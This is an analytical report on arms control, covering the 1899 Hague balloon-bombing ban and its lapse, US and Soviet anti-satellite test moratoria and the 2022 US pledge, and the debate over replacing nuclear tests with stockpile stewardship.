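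Six tests may also be too few because, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, only a small fraction of the designs the United States tested were identical to the warheads that entered service. Computers have improved since those tests, so a state with a large test record might now need fewer.

Developing a new thermonuclear warhead well outside a country's past experience would probably take at least half a dozen tests, several of them above a kiloton. Other countries would very likely notice such a programme. Two or three tests of a few hundred tons each would be much easier to hide and could help an experienced nuclear state finish a compact low-yield weapon or modify an old one with more confidence.

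## Setting an expiry date: the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons

A limit can also end without anyone breaking it. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned bombing from balloons and similar inventions, but only for five years. By the time a country dropped bombs from aircraft in a war, the ban had lapsed and most of the great powers had not joined its replacement.

### What Russia proposed

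In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mouravieff, invited other governments to a conference on limiting armaments. In his note, reprinted in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (Scott, 1915), he complained that countries were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that some new discovery would soon make worthless. The programme he sent out in January 1899 therefore proposed bans on new firearms, new explosives, stronger gunpowder and dropping projectiles from balloons, as well as a freeze on the size of armed forces.

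The conference opened in May 1899. Holls (1900), an American delegate, describes in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* how its committee on armaments dealt with the proposals for land weapons.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| No gunpowder stronger than existing kinds | Rejected unanimously |
| No mining shells (shells with a large explosive charge) for field guns | Rejected, 11 to 10 |
| No new high explosives | Rejected, 12 to 9 |
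| No field gun better than the best in use | Rejected, with two abstentions |
| No new type of musket | No agreement |
| No automatic muskets | Left to governments after 9 votes for, 6 against and 6 abstentions |
| No projectiles or explosives from balloons | Accepted for five years |

The committee accepted only one of these proposals, the ban on bombing from balloons, which no army could yet do well. Russia was the only great power that voted to ban automatic muskets, which were close to entering service.

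A time limit did not save the other proposals. Even a short freeze is hard to accept for a country that is rebuilding its forces. Russia wanted to freeze the size of armies for only five years, but the German delegate, General von Schwarzhoff, objected that German law already provided for the army to grow until 1902 or 1903. He added that the five years would not coincide with Germany's planning periods. Sweden's delegate said that much of its army still followed a system two centuries old, which it could not agree to keep even for five years. The delegates also failed to agree on what counted as a new type of musket, the same difficulty that SALT II's negotiators later faced with missiles. A suggestion to limit the musket ban to a fixed period did not help.

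### From a permanent ban to five years

A subcommittee first voted to ban bombing from balloons permanently. In the full committee William Crozier, an American army captain, moved to limit the ban to five years, and the delegates agreed unanimously. Holls explains that they wanted a ban because nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon, so it might kill people who had nothing to do with the battle without helping the side that dropped it. He adds that they kept the ban short so that governments could reconsider if inventors solved this problem. Crozier also had a more general reason for limiting the ban. He had told the committee that the United States did not think limits on military inventions helped peace.

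The journal article *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference* also reports that governments agreed to the ban partly because aviation was so undeveloped. This was a weak basis for a lasting ban, because the main objection to the weapon would disappear once it became accurate. Later accounts credit Crozier with a bolder argument, that accurate air weapons might shorten wars and so reduce suffering, though Holls does not mention it in his summary of the debate. If that argument were right, a permanent ban would have done harm. But it would also have been a reason to have no ban at all once bombs were accurate, and it does not help in choosing between a five-year ban and a twenty-year one.

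Historians have disagreed about whether Crozier wanted a permanent ban. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* quotes A. Pearce Higgins, who wrote that Crozier tried strenuously to make the ban permanent, and M. Royse, who described the American delegation as perhaps the most active opponent of a permanent ban. Holls's account supports Royse and is more reliable because Holls belonged to the same delegation and drew on Crozier's reports.

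### What the declaration said

For five years, the parties were not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons", nor to do the same by "other new methods of a similar nature". The text, ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, also contains three clauses that weakened the ban:

- It applied only in a war between parties.
- It ceased to apply to a war as soon as a country that was not a party joined in.
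- Any party could leave on a year's notice.

The phrase about "new methods" was unusually far-sighted, since it covered aeroplanes more than four years before one flew. The ban was also simple because, as the arts magazine Cabinet (2003) points out, it did not distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones.

All 26 countries at the conference except Britain signed. The Dutch government's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the official list of parties, records 23 ratifications. The ban's five years ran from the first ratification, on 4 September 1900, and ended on the same day for everyone. China did not ratify until November 1904, so the ban applied to it for less than ten months.

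### The lapse and the renewal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1899 | Governments sign the declaration |
| July 1900 | The first Zeppelin airship flies in Germany |
| September 1900 | The five years begin |
| December 1903 | The Wright brothers make the first powered aeroplane flight |
| September 1905 | The ban expires |
| October 1907 | A second peace conference adopts a new declaration |
| November 1909 | The first countries ratify it |
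| November 1911 | Italy bombs Ottoman forces in Libya from an aeroplane |

No conference met before the ban ran out, so no declaration was in force for more than four years. The history blog Roads to the Great War (2022) notes that by the second conference, the Wrights had shown that controlled, powered flight was possible, and steerable airships had arrived.

The new text, the UK government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), repeated the old ban almost word for word but replaced its five-year term with one "extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference". Eight years had separated the first two conferences, so Scott expected the third in 1915. By then the First World War had begun, and the third conference never met. The 1907 declaration is therefore still formally in force, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1)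 prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a note on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu.

The 1907 declaration has had little effect because few military powers joined it. The table combines the earlier list of parties with the Dutch government's list for 1907, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

| Country | 1899 declaration | 1907 declaration |
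|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified | Signed only |
| Ottoman Empire | Signed only | Signed only |
| United States | Signed; records conflict on ratification | Ratified |
| Britain | Did not sign | Ratified |

Russia, which had proposed the ban, was among the countries that dropped out. The note on lagen.nu attributes the great powers' new caution to progress in aviation. Britain, by contrast, joined, probably because it had more to fear from aircraft than to gain. France and Germany were ahead in airships, and an airship could cross the Channel without meeting the Royal Navy.

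The expiry date made it easy to drop out of the ban. Under a permanent declaration, France or Germany would have had to announce a year in advance that it wanted to be free to bomb from the air. Because the ban expired on its own, each government could drop out by not signing the new one.

The 1907 conference did make one lasting change. The land-war regulations already forbade attacks on undefended towns. After attempts at a permanent ban on air attack failed, the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to that rule so that it covered bombing. This restricted what air forces could attack but not which weapons they could have.

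### Italy's bombing of Libya

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped several small bombs by hand on an Ottoman camp near Tripoli. *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that Italy was free to drop projectiles on Turkish soldiers. Italy had not joined the 1907 declaration, so under the declaration's terms neither side had to observe it.

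Even a permanent ban would probably not have protected the Ottoman troops. The Ottoman Empire had signed the 1899 declaration but not ratified it, so the ban would have covered a war with Italy only if the Ottoman government had ratified it later. A permanent ban might also have failed in 1914. If Britain had still been outside it, Britain's entry into the war would have freed every other country from the ban within days of the first fighting. In both wars the clauses about membership would have mattered at least as much as the expiry date.

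Ethiopia joined the 1907 declaration in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed it. Italy was still not a party, so the declaration gave Ethiopia no legal protection against Italian air attack.

### Did the ban slow anything?

The ban covered use but not design, building or testing, so it did not lengthen any step in developing the next generation of a weapon. Since it applied only in wartime, an army could drop as many practice bombs as it liked in peacetime.

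A ban on use can still slow development indirectly, because a government has less reason to pay for a weapon it is forbidden to use. The expiry date weakened this effect, since a general staff that began work on a bomb-carrying airship in 1900 could expect the ban to have ended by the time the airship was ready. The ban also did not apply in a war against Britain or any other country outside the declaration. The first Zeppelin and the first powered aeroplane both flew in the six years between the signing and the expiry. The Wrights, who built the aeroplane, were private inventors whose work did not depend on an army's plans for bombing.

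The only large war between parties to the ban was the Russo-Japanese War, which began in February 1904 and ended with a peace treaty signed the day after the ban expired. Neither side is known to have bombed from balloons. But both had little reason to try, since balloons were useful for observation but almost useless for bombing, so their restraint is weak evidence of the ban's strength.

### The bans on gas and expanding bullets

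The conference adopted two other declarations on weapons, neither with an expiry date. According to Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, one banned projectiles whose "sole purpose" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The other banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, such as those whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core.

The gas ban failed even though it had no end date. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban arguably did not cover because they were not projectiles. Both sides later fired gas shells. The balloon declaration was broader than the permanent gas declaration but lasted only a short time. Governments may be more willing to ban inventions they cannot foresee if they know when the ban will end.

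The bullet ban lasted much longer, although it started with more opposition. The committee approved it by 20 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against. Britain had developed the Dum Dum bullet in India, and its delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that the army's standard bullet often failed to stop a charging enemy. He accepted the principle of avoiding needless suffering, but he objected to a text that described a bullet's construction, because it would restrict designs that Britain had not yet tried. Crozier proposed banning bullets that caused wounds of "useless cruelty" instead, but the committee never voted on his amendment.

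A Dutch delegate, Jonkheer van Karnebeek, tried to persuade Britain by pointing out that the bullet ban would apply only between parties and so would not restrict Britain's colonial wars. Britain refused but later changed its mind. According to Fandom's *Hague Convention of 1907*, every major power except the United States eventually ratified the bullet declaration. Van Karnebeek had also said that Dutch troops were quite satisfied with their fully jacketed bullet because it penetrated cover better. The ban probably lasted partly because armies could obey it and still have a bullet they liked.

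### Choosing how long a limit lasts

An expiry date can make a treaty easier to sign, and it lets governments revise the terms without the embarrassment of withdrawing. The events of 1899 offer only modest support for this. The United States signed the five-year ban on bombing but neither of the permanent declarations. Britain signed none of the three, despite the short term of the bombing ban. The subcommittee had been willing to make that ban permanent, which suggests that the delegates gave up a longer commitment from most countries mainly to satisfy one.

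A limit with an expiry date may end just as the weapon becomes useful, when renewal is hardest. In 1899 no country could say whether it would gain or lose from air power. By 1907 some could, and those with the best prospects were the least willing to sign again. This fits Koubi's conclusion that states can agree to restrict research and development only early in a race, though the balloon ban restricted only use.

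A clause allowing withdrawal on notice gives a government much the same freedom as an expiry date. The 1899 declaration had both, so Crozier could have kept the United States free to respond to new inventions without the five-year term. If nobody acts, a limit with an expiry date ends, while one with only a withdrawal clause stays in force until some country publicly decides to leave and accepts the blame. A withdrawal clause therefore protects the limit better when the weapon is still immature.

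If governments insist on an expiry date, the drafters can require a review conference at least a year before it and keep the limit in force during talks. The signatories of the Washington treaty extended their ten-year halt on battleship building in 1930, before it ran out, but the governments at The Hague met two years after the balloon ban had expired. A term that depends on a future event needs a fallback date, because the event may never happen.

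## Restraint without a treaty: moratoria on anti-satellite tests

A moratorium has no notice period, so a government can end it at any time. Governments have still relied mainly on moratoria to restrain anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), which destroy, damage or disrupt satellites. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a treaty three times in 1978 and 1979, but President Carter broke off the talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (Hunter 1995, *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World*).

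### Which weapons need a destructive test

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, a yearly survey by a US organisation that studies space security, finds 13 countries developing counterspace weapons. It sorts the weapons into five categories. The table splits direct-ascent missiles, which fly straight from the earth to the target, into two types because they need different tests.

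| Weapon | How it attacks | Need for a destructive test |
|---|---|---|
| Co-orbital weapon | A satellite approaches its target in orbit, then explodes, rams it or disrupts it | Moderate, since it can rehearse the approach harmlessly |
| Direct-ascent missile, nuclear | Explodes within a few kilometres of the satellite | Low, since a near pass is enough |
| Direct-ascent missile, non-nuclear | Hits the satellite | High |
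| Laser or other directed energy | Blinds or damages sensors | Low |
| Jamming | Drowns out radio signals | None |
| Cyberattack | Interferes with computers in space or on the ground | None |

The need for destructive tests depends mostly on how accurate the weapon has to be. Program 437, an American missile in service from 1964, carried a 1.4-megaton warhead that would probably have destroyed any satellite within eight kilometres. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that the Air Force tested it about ten times by flying it past old rocket bodies and other debris. The Soviet interceptor of the same period used shrapnel effective at up to 50 metres. A missile with no warhead has to hit the satellite. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometres a second, so a missile that arrives a thousandth of a second late misses by 7.5 metres.

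Engineers can test much of an anti-satellite missile without hitting a satellite. They can fire it at an empty point in space to test the rocket and its guidance, and aim it at a star to test whether the infrared sensor finds and follows a small source of heat. They can also practise the collision against a ballistic missile above the atmosphere, because the target is not in orbit and nearly all the fragments fall back to earth.

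### The Soviet moratorium and the American test

The Soviet Union began testing its interceptor, the Istrebitel Sputnikov ("satellite fighter"), in the 1960s. After launch, it changed its orbit several times to pass close to the target, then exploded. Mowthorpe, in *The Russian space threat and a defense against it with guardian satellites*, explains that the first version needed two orbits to reach its target, which gave the other side several hours to notice and move its satellite.

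Hunter counts seven tests between 1968 and 1971, five of them successful. Although no moratorium required it, the Soviet Union then paused testing until 1976, when it resumed with the same weapon. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) puts the debris from the whole series at nearly 900 pieces larger than 10 centimetres. The last test was on 18 June 1982. The Foundation considers it possibly successful, while Hunter calls it a failure.

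In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, declared that his country would not launch anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet Union also submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that would have required countries to dismantle existing systems.

The United States was then developing a weapon of its own. An F-15 fighter would carry a two-stage missile to high altitude and launch it into space, where a small homing vehicle would separate and steer into a satellite. According to *Status of the U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the Air Force planned twelve flight tests. The Air Force fired the missile at a point in space in January 1984 and at a star in November, and considered the November test only a partial success.

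Congress had begun to require the president to certify, before any test against an object in space, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons and that the test was necessary to avoid clear and irrevocable harm to national security. Reagan did so on 20 August 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). On 13 September the missile destroyed Solwind, an American research satellite, about 555 kilometres up. The last tracked fragment stayed in orbit until 2004.

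The Soviet Union could now have argued that its condition had lapsed, but it did not resume its interception tests. Congress responded in December 1985 by banning tests of the F-15 missile against objects in space until 30 September 1986, and later extended the ban. According to PLRC, an American website critical of nuclear weapons, the ban was also conditional and would end if the Soviet Union broke its own moratorium.

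The Air Force had planned to fire at balloons in orbit in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. It fired at stars instead, in August and September. By then it had flown five of twelve planned tests and hit one object. The Air Force ended the programme in March 1988.

### What ended the F-15 missile

The Air Force's anti-satellite programme had rising costs, delays and technical problems before the ban on target tests. GAO reported in June 1985 that the estimated cost had risen from $3.9 billion to $4.1 billion in a year, and that the date for the first usable weapons had slipped by a year. Congress caused part of that delay through a separate measure, which withheld money for parts until it received a report on arms control. Before the first shot at a target, a technical review listed 30 concerns, 14 about the target vehicle and 16 about the weapon,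 and put the chance of meeting every major objective below 50 percent. The Air Force promised to resolve the concerns, and its first shot succeeded, but one hit is little evidence of the weapon's reliability.

The ban lengthened the testing stage of development. In early 1987 the Pentagon was planning three tests against targets for 1988, about two years later than it had originally intended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Space Satellite-Killer Tests Planned*, it hoped to have its first usable weapons "very early in the 1990s". PLRC gives 1987 as the original goal, so the ban could explain about two years of a delay of at least three.

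The ban explains much less of the cost. GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986) put spending on the contracts at about $10 million a month. The programme lasted about 27 months after the ban began, so even if all that spending had been wasted, the ban would have cost some $270 million, less than 7 percent of the 1985 estimate. Skytrailer's *F-15 ASAT*, a page on an aviation website, gives a 1986 estimate of $5.3 billion. If that figure is right, the estimated cost rose by $1.2 billion, far more than the ban could have added in so short a time. In a March 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), the Reagan administration blamed Congress for many of the problems, but it was trying to get the ban lifted.

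The armed services' own priorities probably mattered too. According to Hunter, the administration justified the weapon partly by the need to destroy Soviet satellites that could find American warships, but a senior admiral told Congress that the Navy knew how to handle them. The admiral in charge of a 1985 exercise said his fleet crossed most of the Atlantic without the Soviet Union finding it. The Navy supported the missile more strongly later in the decade. The Air Force had to pay for the missile, and its budget for two years was $18 billion less than it had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Air Force for the Lean Years* (1988). Skytrailer says the service was never keen on the missile and had proposed cancelling it in 1987, but provides no documents to support this.

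In the spring of 1988, after the cancellation, the House of Representatives rejected a permanent ban by 205 votes to 197, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. The Air Force did not revive the missile, but this is weak evidence about whether the ban had been the main obstacle in 1986, because GAO had warned that restarting the programme would be difficult and very costly once the contracts had ended.

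The official Air Force history, *Antisatellite Systems*, attributes the cancellation to both budget limits and congressional restrictions, which seems right. Without the ban, the Air Force would probably have tested against targets in 1986 and might have had a few weapons in service before the budget cuts. Because of the ban, the missile was still unproven when money ran short, which made it easy to cut.

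The restriction named only one weapon, so it did not stop the Air Force from moving some of its effort to other ways of attacking satellites. The 1987 plans included a study of ground-based lasers and a ground-launched missile. By 1988 the Air Force was working on alternatives, and Congress later authorised a new programme.

### What the Soviet Union developed without tests

The Reagan administration argued in *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) that the Soviet Union gave up nothing with its moratorium because its interceptor was "proven and deployed", and that it was holding back to constrain the United States. If so, the moratorium preserved a Soviet lead by encouraging Congress to stop the American tests.

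The test record suggests the lead was smaller than that. The interceptor's last clear success was in May 1978. It failed in April 1980 and twice more in early 1981, and the result of the 1982 test is disputed. Mowthorpe cites an estimated kill probability of 70 to 80 percent, which seems high given those results. The Soviet Union had a weapon in service while the United States had none, but the Soviets stopped testing when the weapon most needed work.

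The Soviet Union last attacked a target in orbit in 1982, but its engineers kept developing interceptors. Weapons and Warfare reports that an upgraded interceptor was operational from 1991 to 1993. The country also developed Naryad, an interceptor that could launch quickly from missile silos and reach a much wider range of orbits. The Secure World Foundation lists two flights, in November 1990 and December 1991, that briefly entered space without going into orbit and had no target. A third, in December 1994, put an amateur radio satellite into orbit and may secretly have carried an interceptor that then broke up, leaving 27 tracked pieces.

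Another project, Kontakt, was a missile for the MiG-31 fighter, roughly comparable to the F-15 weapon. It was reportedly ready for flight tests around 1991, according to Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the US foreign policy institute FPRI, mentions another project, Skif, a laser platform intended for orbit.

The moratorium therefore ended test attacks on targets but not design, building or flights without a target. None of the new weapons was in regular use by the mid-1990s. The end of the Soviet Union and the loss of military funding explain this more simply than the moratorium does, since the moratorium had not stopped Naryad from flying.

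### Four countries destroy satellites

After Solwind, no country destroyed a satellite with a missile for more than 21 years. Four countries have done so since.

| Date | Country | Altitude (km) | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | 865 | 3,536 |
| February 2008 | United States | 247 | 174 |
| March 2019 | India | About 300 | More than 100 |
| November 2021 | Russia | About 470 | More than 1,800 |

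China, the United States, India and Russia each hit one of their own satellites without breaking a binding agreement. The American ban had lapsed, China and India had made no pledge, and the Soviet declaration of 1983 had never been a treaty. The restraint of the 1980s lasted long after the Cold War rivalry that produced it, but only the United States and the Soviet Union had taken part.

The tests came late in each programme. China fired its missile in 2005 without a known target and flew it past a satellite in 2006 before hitting one in 2007, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The United States had no dedicated missile, so the Navy used a ship-launched missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed spy satellite that was already falling towards the atmosphere. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Russian spaceflight, calls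 the interception a thinly veiled demonstration in response to China.

The Secure World Foundation counts eleven known or suspected flights of Russia's ground-launched Nudol missile, at least eight of them probably successful. Nudol first flew successfully in late 2015 but did not attack a satellite until November 2021. In those six years, Russia improved the missile with tests that a ban on destroying satellites would have allowed.

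### The American pledge of 2022

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) describes this as the first such commitment by a space-faring nation. A Russian test five months earlier had created debris that would endanger satellites for years.

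The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It depends heavily on satellites and had not destroyed one since 2008. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that, since the Cold War, the country had never said it intended to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the announcement as making an implicit policy official.

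Limiting a kind of test also avoided the need to define an anti-satellite weapon, a problem that had defeated earlier proposals. The Reagan administration had objected in 1987 that nobody could write such a definition, because many other systems can also attack satellites, and that small-scale cheating would be hard to detect. A destroyed satellite, however, leaves fragments that several countries can track, so a violation would be obvious. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* explains that American diplomats had stopped arguing over which objects counted as weapons and begun asking which behaviour was responsible.

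On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. The Stimson Center counts 34 countries that have joined the United States. European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reports a joint commitment by all 27 members of the European Union. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites since 2007, only the United States has made the commitment. Most of the countries that joined it had no missile to test, so their commitments show support for a rule more than they restrain a programme.

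The pledge is still voluntary in 2026. Secure World Foundation's *The Role of NGOs* (2023) considers whether such declarations and UN resolutions could become binding law. That usually requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law demands it, and opposition from China and Russia makes that belief harder to show. No country has openly destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021, but the previous two gaps between such tests lasted eleven years and more than two and a half years.

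### What the pledge leaves open

The American pledge is narrower in some ways than the ban Congress imposed in 1985, but broader in others because it covers every American direct-ascent missile.

| Test | Congress's ban of 1985 | US pledge of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A missile fired at an empty point or a star | Allowed | Allowed |
| A missile passing close to a satellite without hitting it | Forbidden for the F-15 missile | Allowed |
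| A missile launched from the earth that destroys a satellite | Forbidden for the F-15 missile | Forbidden |
| A satellite approaching another satellite | Not covered | Allowed |
| An interceptor in orbit that destroys a satellite | Not covered | Allowed |
| An interceptor that hits a ballistic missile | Not covered | Allowed |

The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the pledge's wording would not stop the United States from developing a direct-ascent weapon, since it could test one against simulated targets. The United States could follow the same steps as the Russian programme did before its destructive test in November 2021 without breaking the pledge.

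Close approaches in orbit have become more common. In 2017 a Russian satellite released an object at about 250 kilometres an hour, and in 2020 another released one at about 700. The objects had no known target, but US officials treated both releases as weapon tests. Satellites also make similar manoeuvres for inspection and repair, so observers often cannot tell what a manoeuvre is for. According to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026), the head of US Space Command said in April 2026 that Russia was now fielding operational weapons of this type. He did not name the system, but the article identifies it as Nivelir, a programme whose satellites have shadowed American spy satellites.

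The United States has developed much of the technology for co-orbital anti-satellite weapons without an acknowledged weapons programme, according to *US Co-Orbital Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Brett, 2026). *Checkmate?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Russian satellites manoeuvring near a radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. According to the paper, Russia is unlikely to destroy the satellite but could damage it with little warning. A limit on such manoeuvres might set a minimum distance between satellites unless both owners agree to an approach. Other countries could check compliance by tracking the satellites.

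Missile defence is the largest gap in the pledge. The interceptor that destroyed the American satellite in 2008 came from a missile-defence programme, and the Navy can still test the same type against ballistic missiles. Golden Dome, the planned American nationwide defence, would add interceptors in orbit. The pledge covers only weapons that ascend from the earth, so it would not cover a test in which an orbiting interceptor destroyed a satellite. The ABM Treaty's ban on testing space-based defences no longer applies.

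FPRI reports that Russia is investing in nuclear-armed satellites and in weapons that would attack the earth from orbit, partly to get around American missile defences. A nuclear-armed satellite would need hardly any accuracy, since the Starfish test of 1962 damaged even distant satellites. The 2022 pledge does not cover nuclear-armed satellites, although the Outer Space Treaty does.

### Fewer weapons or less debris?

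The pledge limits debris more directly than it limits weapons. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. China's 2007 test produced about half of the total. Over 2,500 pieces from that test were still in orbit after 18 years, about nine tenths of everything that remains, according to the foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The test took place at 865 kilometres, where the air is too thin to slow the fragments quickly. Another test at that height could undo the gains from years of restraint, whereas a test at 250 kilometres would do far less lasting harm.

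There is little evidence that the pledge has slowed the development of any weapon. The United States gave up a kind of test it had no plans to hold, and the states with active missile programmes did not join. The spread of other weapons does not prove that the pledge redirected military effort towards them. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports widespread jamming of satellite navigation signals, but armies have good reasons to prefer jamming whatever the rules on missiles, because it is cheap, reversible and useful against receivers on the ground.

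The congressional ban slowed a weapon because it had three features that the pledge lacks. It had the force of law, it applied before the missile was proven, and it forbade any shot at an object in space, including a balloon that would have left little debris. To slow new weapons in the same way, a modern agreement would have to cover near passes and space-based interceptors as well as collisions. It would also need an exception for inspection and repair, which would be the hardest clause to write.

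## Replacing nuclear tests with computer simulation

Nuclear warheads are harder to test indirectly than anti-satellite missiles because a test ban forbids detonating them. Since 1992 the United States has relied on stockpile stewardship, which uses simulations and laboratory experiments in place of nuclear tests. How much a ban slows its designers therefore depends on how well these substitutes work.

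### How the laboratories certify a warhead

A test ban covers only a small part of the weapon. According to the National Academies, a modern American warhead has about 6,000 parts, and the ban affects only those that produce the nuclear explosion. Engineers can still test everything else, as they did with the B61-12's steerable tail.

The laboratories also take warheads apart to look for damage. In 2002 they were withdrawing 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random every two years. If one warhead in ten has a flaw, the chance that 22 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.9²², or about 10 percent, so inspectors had roughly a 90 percent chance of finding such a flaw.

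The laboratories judge the nuclear parts with several kinds of evidence:

- Simulation codes calculate how a warhead behaves. Scientists run them on designs that the United States exploded before 1992 and compare the results with the old measurements.
- Subcritical experiments show how plutonium responds to explosives.
- X-ray machines photograph the mock-up in a hydrodynamic test while explosives crush it.
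- Lasers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, heat and compress tiny samples to conditions otherwise found in nuclear explosions. They can also make a pellet of hydrogen fuel fuse.

Scientists then compare the margin with the uncertainty. The margin is the difference between a warhead's predicted performance and the minimum it needs to work. The uncertainty is how far off the prediction could be. The table uses invented numbers for a part that must reach at least 100 units to work.

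| Case | Predicted performance | Uncertainty | Margin | Margin ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design | 130 | ±10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Same design with one new material | 125 | ±20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| New design, far from any past test | 140 | ±50 | 40 | 0.8 |

The new design has the highest predicted performance, but it is the only one that could fail if the prediction is wrong by the estimated amount. The laboratories can improve the ratio of margin to uncertainty by reducing the uncertainty through experiments or by changing the warhead to widen the margin. The method depends on an honest estimate of the uncertainty, which is hardest to make when nobody has tested a similar design.

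Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, separately tell the president whether any warhead needs a nuclear test. Before they do, scientists from a rival laboratory and an internal "red team" look for mistakes in the assessment. So far nobody in this process has asked for a test.

### George Miller's defence of the method

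After new calls for nuclear testing, George Miller, who directed Livermore until 2012, reviewed the use of simulation in its place. In his technical assessment, *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), he concluded that the United States does not currently need tests to keep high confidence in its warheads.

He argues that ending tests did not remove a statistical guarantee, because tests had never certified warheads statistically. Applying the inspectors' 90 percent standard to explosions would have required 22 tests of each type every two years, or 176 for the eight designs in the 2002 stockpile. The United States conducted 96 tests of all kinds in 1962, its busiest year. In the last decade of testing, it exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always a newly made one. Almost no test reproduced the conditions in which the armed forces would use the weapon.

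Tests also revealed little about why a weapon worked. Scientists could infer the yield from instruments outside the device, but they had to work out most of the details from calculations and other experiments. Certification was therefore always a matter of expert judgement, and a nuclear test was often not the most important evidence.

Miller reports that supercomputers have become ten million times more powerful in thirty years, which is a doubling about every fifteen months. Scientists can now include physics in their calculations that they previously had to leave out. In the testing era, they often had to adjust a code differently for different tests of the same family of designs. Today one code can match the tests of a broad category of warheads, often without significant adjustment, though no single approach yet matches the whole American test record.

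His most striking example is a puzzle from the 1960s, when Livermore's new codes seemed to show that nuclear tests violated the conservation of energy. Scientists solved it through better theory, simulation and experiments under stockpile stewardship, which shows that laboratory work can explain things that decades of testing did not. But a code that matches every past test can still be wrong about a design unlike any of them. Designers had built working warheads for decades with codes that got something basic wrong, because they adjusted the codes until they matched the tests.

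Miller accepts that simulation is valid only while changes are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and the warhead has enough margin. Warheads refurbished over the past thirty years easily meet both conditions, and he compares them to a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s. The laboratories are only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from those they tested.

Miller is not neutral, since he helped create the programme and his old laboratory published the assessment. However, he told Congress in March 1992 that accepting tighter limits on testing would be "imprudent", so he has changed his mind. Outsiders cannot check much of his evidence because it is classified. He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and recommends a new external review, the first since 1999.

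### Mark Schneider's case for testing

Miller was answering Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank that favours strong nuclear forces. In September 2025 Schneider argued that American warheads had become less reliable after more than thirty years without tests. He compared stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without a test flight. Miller replied that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. That is a weak answer because, as Miller acknowledges, manufacturers still test the aircraft extensively.

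Schneider's best evidence comes from the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. He presented it at a December 2025 symposium, recorded in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg 2026). Four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve. A large fraction of the warheads for the Polaris submarine missile would have been duds, according to a 1987 Livermore report that Miller himself co-wrote.

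The National Academies examined this argument in 2002 and found that almost all the problems either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from too little testing during development. All the failures occurred within three years of a weapon entering service. The record therefore shows the danger of fielding new warheads without enough tests, which is a good reason for caution about the new designs that the laboratories are now considering. It does not show that well-tested warheads become unreliable with age.

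Thomas Scheber, another former defence official, told the symposium about two more recent problems. One warhead still in the stockpile had failed a nuclear test before 1992, and nobody has explained why. Engineers changed the design and the servicing procedures but could not confirm the repair with another test. In another warhead, they had doubts about a movable part that let the user choose between different effects, so they disabled it. The lack of testing probably deprived the armed forces of this capability, though the weapon remained usable.

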